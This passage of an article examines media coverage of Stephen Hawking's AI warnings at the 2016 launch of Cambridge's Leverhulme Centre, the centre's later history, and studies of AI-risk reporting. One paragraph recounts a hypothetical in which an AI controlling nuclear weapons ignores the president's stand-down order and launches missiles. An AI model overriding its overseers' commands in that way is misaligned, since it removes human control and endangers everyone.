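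The BBC interviewed her at the event and gave a clearer account of what she meant. She was troubled by the enthusiasm, especially in Japan, for using robots to care for old and sick people. She did not expect machines to replace humans in work that needs empathy, but she thought governments might be tempted to use them anyway to cut the cost of care. She wanted people to consider whether such care would be dehumanising, and said, "I'm scared of that." She was not worried about imminent extinction, and was less convinced than Hawking that AI was advancing at breakneck speed.

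The BBC used her concern to argue that the centre's programme was more practical than Hawking's speech suggested. Its own example was whether a driverless car should protect its passengers or pedestrians. Yet the caption on its video of Hawking was "AI could be the worst thing for humanity", which left out his point that it could also be the best.

### Terminators

The BBC ended by calling such questions more urgent than "the threat from some future Terminator". Other outlets referred to the killer robot of the 1984 film less sceptically. AFP said in its second sentence that the centre would look into "'Terminator' style military droids", a lurid description of a project on regulating autonomous weapons. ShortList's *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing to happen* told readers to run for the hills and said Hawking had done little to dispel the image of "Terminator-induced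 apocalypses", but it later quoted his hopes for AI at length.

ScienceAlert gave a balanced account of the speech but said that CSER already offered courses in subjects such as "Terminator Studies", probably because it took a joke about the institute literally.

Calum Chace, who wrote *Surviving AI*, objected to this imagery in a post that same week (Chace, 2016). He also gave Sky News an interview about the launch that month. He recalled that after Hawking's earlier warnings, "for a year or so the papers were full of pictures of the Terminator". He attributed this to journalists being busy and good news not selling.

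Chace granted that the picture gets people's attention, but complained that researchers cringe at it and may then understate the real risks, or stop talking about them in public, as he said senior people at Google had done. If he was right, frightening coverage could leave the public with less reliable information about danger. He offered no count of the pictures and little evidence about the researchers, so his account is an informed observer's impression. He did not think Hawking had changed his mind, and wrote that Hawking had "repeated his remarks" from a couple of years before.

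The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, also described Hawking as repeating himself, but it directed its criticism at the warnings rather than the press. It argued that talk of doom flatters technology leaders and attracts "generous funding" to researchers, and that the program which had won at Go only refined methods from the 1980s. It considered lost jobs and social instability the real dangers. The point about funding may be true of some people, but it does not affect whether the warnings are correct. Several of the centre's own projects were on subjects close to these social dangers.

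The article's main example, an imagined AI in charge of the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War, also supports part of Hawking's case. The system mistakes a reactor accident for a Soviet attack. The president orders it to stand down, but it takes the president's shaky voice as a sign of coercion and launches the missiles. The article blames human incompetence, because the machine only followed its programming. But the machine still ends humanity without malice, and it is far less capable than the superintelligence Hawking feared.

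## Hawking, the centre and AI news after the launch, 2016 to 2026

### Two remarks in November 2017

A little over a year after the launch, Hawking's views on AI were in the news twice within about a week. He was much gloomier in an interview with Wired than he had been in Cambridge, but in a speech in Lisbon he nearly repeated his Cambridge remarks.

"I fear that AI may replace humans altogether," Hawking told Wired, as Galeon (2017) reported for the site Futurism. Hawking also said that humanity had reached "the point of no return" and needed a second planet, partly because of AI and partly because of population growth. Galeon placed the remark about replacement straight after "The genie is out of the bottle." In the longer passage quoted on Slashdot, a technology news site, the remark instead follows a sentence in which Hawking said that "we need to move forward on artificial intelligence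 development" while staying mindful of the dangers. Galeon therefore seems to have cut the one sentence in which Hawking supported the technology.

Hawking also gave a new reason for the fear. People design computer viruses, he said, so someone will design an AI that replicates itself, and it will be a new form of life that outperforms humans. On Reddit he had worried about a competent machine with a badly chosen goal, and in Cambridge about a machine with a will of its own. In this new argument, the danger starts with a person who builds something harmful, perhaps on purpose. Research on how to give machines the right goals would do little to stop such a person.

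Price (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Fortune on 3 November, wrote that Hawking thinks robots "will actually replace humanity completely" one day. Hawking had said that he feared they may. Price had some excuse, because Hawking did say without qualification that self-replicating AI would outperform humans, but that doesn't mean it would replace them.

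Three days later Hawking spoke at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. He said that success in creating effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, and added, "Or the worst. We just don't know." Detrick reported that he again hoped to see disease and poverty ended and the planet repaired, and that he warned of weapons, oppression and economic disruption, as he had in the Cambridge speech. He was optimistic that people and AI could live together in harmony if people prepared for the risks. He suggested that everyone "stop for a moment" and think about AI's benefit to society as well as its capabilities. Slashdot quoted this suggestion, but its headline mentioned only that AI could be the "worst event".

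The different occasions explain the shifts in Hawking's tone better than changes of mind do. The Wired interview dealt with whether humanity could survive on Earth, while in Lisbon he was asking a technology audience to work on AI's benefits. Comparing each remark only with the one before would suggest that he mellowed in October 2016, despaired a year later and recovered within days, which is unlikely. Silicon UK's claim that he had mellowed by 2016 calls for the same caution. Better evidence of a change would be a consistent difference across several similar occasions, or Hawking's own statement that he had changed his mind.

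### What became of the centre

Hawking died in March 2018. A copy of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's home page stored in September 2025 still displayed his best-or-worst line about powerful AI. The text may be years old, because the page also named Huw Price as academic director, a post that Stephen Cave now holds.

Elsewhere on its site, the centre misquotes Hawking's launch speech. He said AI "will be" the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, but the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *About the project* quotes him as saying "likely to be". That wording comes from his Reddit answer, which CSER had quoted when it announced the grant in 2015. The university's appeal to donors, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, contains the same mistake. Anyone relying on these pages would think Hawking had been more cautious at the launch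 than he was.

The centre's research grew from seven projects at the launch to ten, Huw Price wrote in an article for the European Philosophy of Science Association. Most involved more than one university. Price called the projects the "root structure" of a new community, meaning that each was supposed to produce results and attract outside researchers.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence now groups its work into five programmes. "Kinds of intelligence" compares machines with humans and other animals, and shares its name with a project that Business Insider India listed in 2016. "AI: Futures and responsibility" is the closest to Hawking's long-term worry, because it covers how to make the development of AI demonstrably safe. "AI: Trust and society" covers fairness, accountability and democracy in systems that people already use, and "AI: Innovation & Praxis" develops tools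 and methods for building beneficial AI.

The fifth programme, "AI: Narratives and justice", includes a project with the Royal Society on how fictional and factual stories about intelligent machines affect research on the technology, its reception and its regulation, according to the centre's *AI: Narratives and Justice*. The project is relevant to newspaper coverage of the launch, because some reporters had mentioned Terminators when they covered the new centre.

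Some of the recent work is much more technical. The University of Cambridge's job advertisement *Research Assistant (Fixed Term)* describes a two-year project to build a benchmark that measures how well AI agents handle real data science tasks. The project is far narrower than questions about the end of civilisation, but anyone worried about machines that outperform people needs some way to measure what those machines can do.

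Members of the centre have also advised governments. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits them with contributing to a British parliamentary committee's report on AI and to American and European strategies. It also says the United Nations asked them to lead one of four tracks at its AI for Good summit, where they focused on trust in AI. The university has an interest in showing that its research matters, and contributing to a report does not prove that the report changed anything. The advisory work has continued, and in July 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity published news of the centre's members at an EU scientific panel.

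That institute has been the centre's home since 21 November 2023, when Cambridge brought the centre together with CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI systems itself. Cambridge had deliberately set up the centre separately from CSER in 2015, and the two kept their own names and subjects within the institute. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* marked the occasion by saying that new technologies might help to eradicate disease, but that the worst outcomes "could be existential".

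Cave, the institute's first director, put the point differently from Hawking. He argued that neither triumph nor calamity is inevitable, and called disruptive technologies double-edged swords, which can be very good and very bad at the same time. His example was nuclear energy, which might help solve the climate crisis but also threatens to obliterate everyone.

By then the centre also taught a master's course in AI ethics and society, which was entering its fourth year. Its students included lawyers, artists, journalists and people from large technology companies, city councils and the National Health Service. The centre had just started a second degree, in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. Reporters did not include either course among the projects they described in 2016.

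In 2026 Rachel Adams is executive director, and Cave is academic director of the centre and co-director of the institute. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's announcement of her appointment, Adams founded and runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on inclusive and equitable ways of governing AI. The arrangement may be temporary. The University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity* offered the executive director's job for one year from 1 January 2026, at three days a week, to cover for the academic director's work at the institute. The advertisement does not name Adams, but the post matches hers.

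It does name the centre's two remaining partner universities, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Oxford was still a partner when Price wrote about the ten projects, but the centre no longer lists it as one.

The Leverhulme grant was for ten years, but neither Huw Price nor Trinity College's *Pioneering intelligent futures* gave an end date. Ten years from the opening is October 2026, though the funding may have started on a different date. The centre still names the Leverhulme Trust as its funder. The university also invites donations from individuals and companies, and lists fundraising among the executive director's duties.

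### How newspapers covered AI in 2018

The launch was an unusual AI story for its time, judging by a study from Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting by six British news outlets, including the Guardian. Nearly 60% of the articles were about, or started from, industry products or announcements. Industry also supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice the share from academia. They concluded that the coverage often amplified self-interested claims about AI's value and treated the technology mainly as a private commercial matter, which left little room for public action.

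In October 2016, by contrast, a university made the announcement, a charity paid for the centre, and most of the people quoted were academics. They talked about regulating weapons and who should be accountable for decisions, which are matters for governments at least as much as for companies. But the story reached the newspapers in an ordinary way. The university had a centre to promote and issued a press release with a famous name in it, and several outlets followed the release's order and wording. Universities also benefit from publicity, so academic sources do not guarantee disinterested coverage.

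Brennen and Nielsen also found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination. The headlines about Hawking do not follow this pattern, as the right-leaning Telegraph and the more liberal Independent both used the word "disaster". But a single speech by a celebrity may give editors less choice of subject than eight months of AI news, so the headlines are weak evidence against this pattern.

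### News before and after ChatGPT

The 2018 figures cover a period before most people had used a chatbot. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared the six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, again including the Guardian, none of which required a subscription. The monthly average rose more than sixfold, from 132 articles to 842, although they report a tenfold rise in their abstract.

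The researchers used a program to label the semantic frames in some 49,000 sentences about AI, then picked out the frames connected with danger. In linguistics, a semantic frame is the situation that a word calls up, which is narrower than the framing of a whole report. The verb "warn", for instance, implies a speaker who gives the warning and a topic it concerns.

The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that increase could be due to length, because the average article mentioned AI a third more often after the release and so had more chances to include such a frame. But danger frames also grew from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, which longer articles alone would not cause. The warning frame by itself became three times as common.

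Two people then read 400 of the danger sentences, half from before ChatGPT and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. In the rest, AI was helping against a danger, or the risk was unclear or balanced by benefits. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but vague references to the threat of AI also roughly doubled. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused these changes. They also looked only at sentences that mention AI, so they could miss a reassuring sentence just before or after, such as Hawking's "We do not yet know which".

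According to their review of earlier research, AI reporting began to increase sharply between about 2014 and 2016, and most studies found its tone positive overall. Hawking therefore spoke as newspapers were taking up the subject, and the "disaster" headlines were probably darker than the usual AI story of the time.

### Which risks the news covers

Coverage of AI's dangers can grow without more coverage of existential risk, the danger Hawking is remembered for. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find and summarise harms in the articles, producing 47,731 summaries from about 16,000 of them. Societal risks were the most common of six categories, followed by risks to legal rights, content safety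 and cognition. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers studied 31,252 articles from six countries, including Britain, over the same period. They sorted the harms into different categories, taken from an MIT risk repository. The largest category was "Socioeconomic & Environmental" risks, which were more prominent in British, American, Australian and South African outlets than in Indian or Israeli ones. American outlets on the left gave most attention to this category, while those on the right gave most to malicious actors and misuse.

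Environmental harm thus comes last in one study and belongs to the leading category in the other, largely because the MIT list combines it with economic harm. Such rankings depend heavily on how researchers define the categories. Both studies also used the same news database, and the researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they identified, often because of paywalls. The studies' agreement that social and economic harms get the most coverage is therefore weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

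Still, the low rank of existential risk helps correct the impression the launch headlines give. Most of the dangers Hawking listed at Cambridge (weapons, oppression and economic disruption) are closer to what newspapers later covered than the end of humanity is. None of these four studies measures the effect of the Guardian's report. They count what outlets published, and only surveys could show what readers came to believe.
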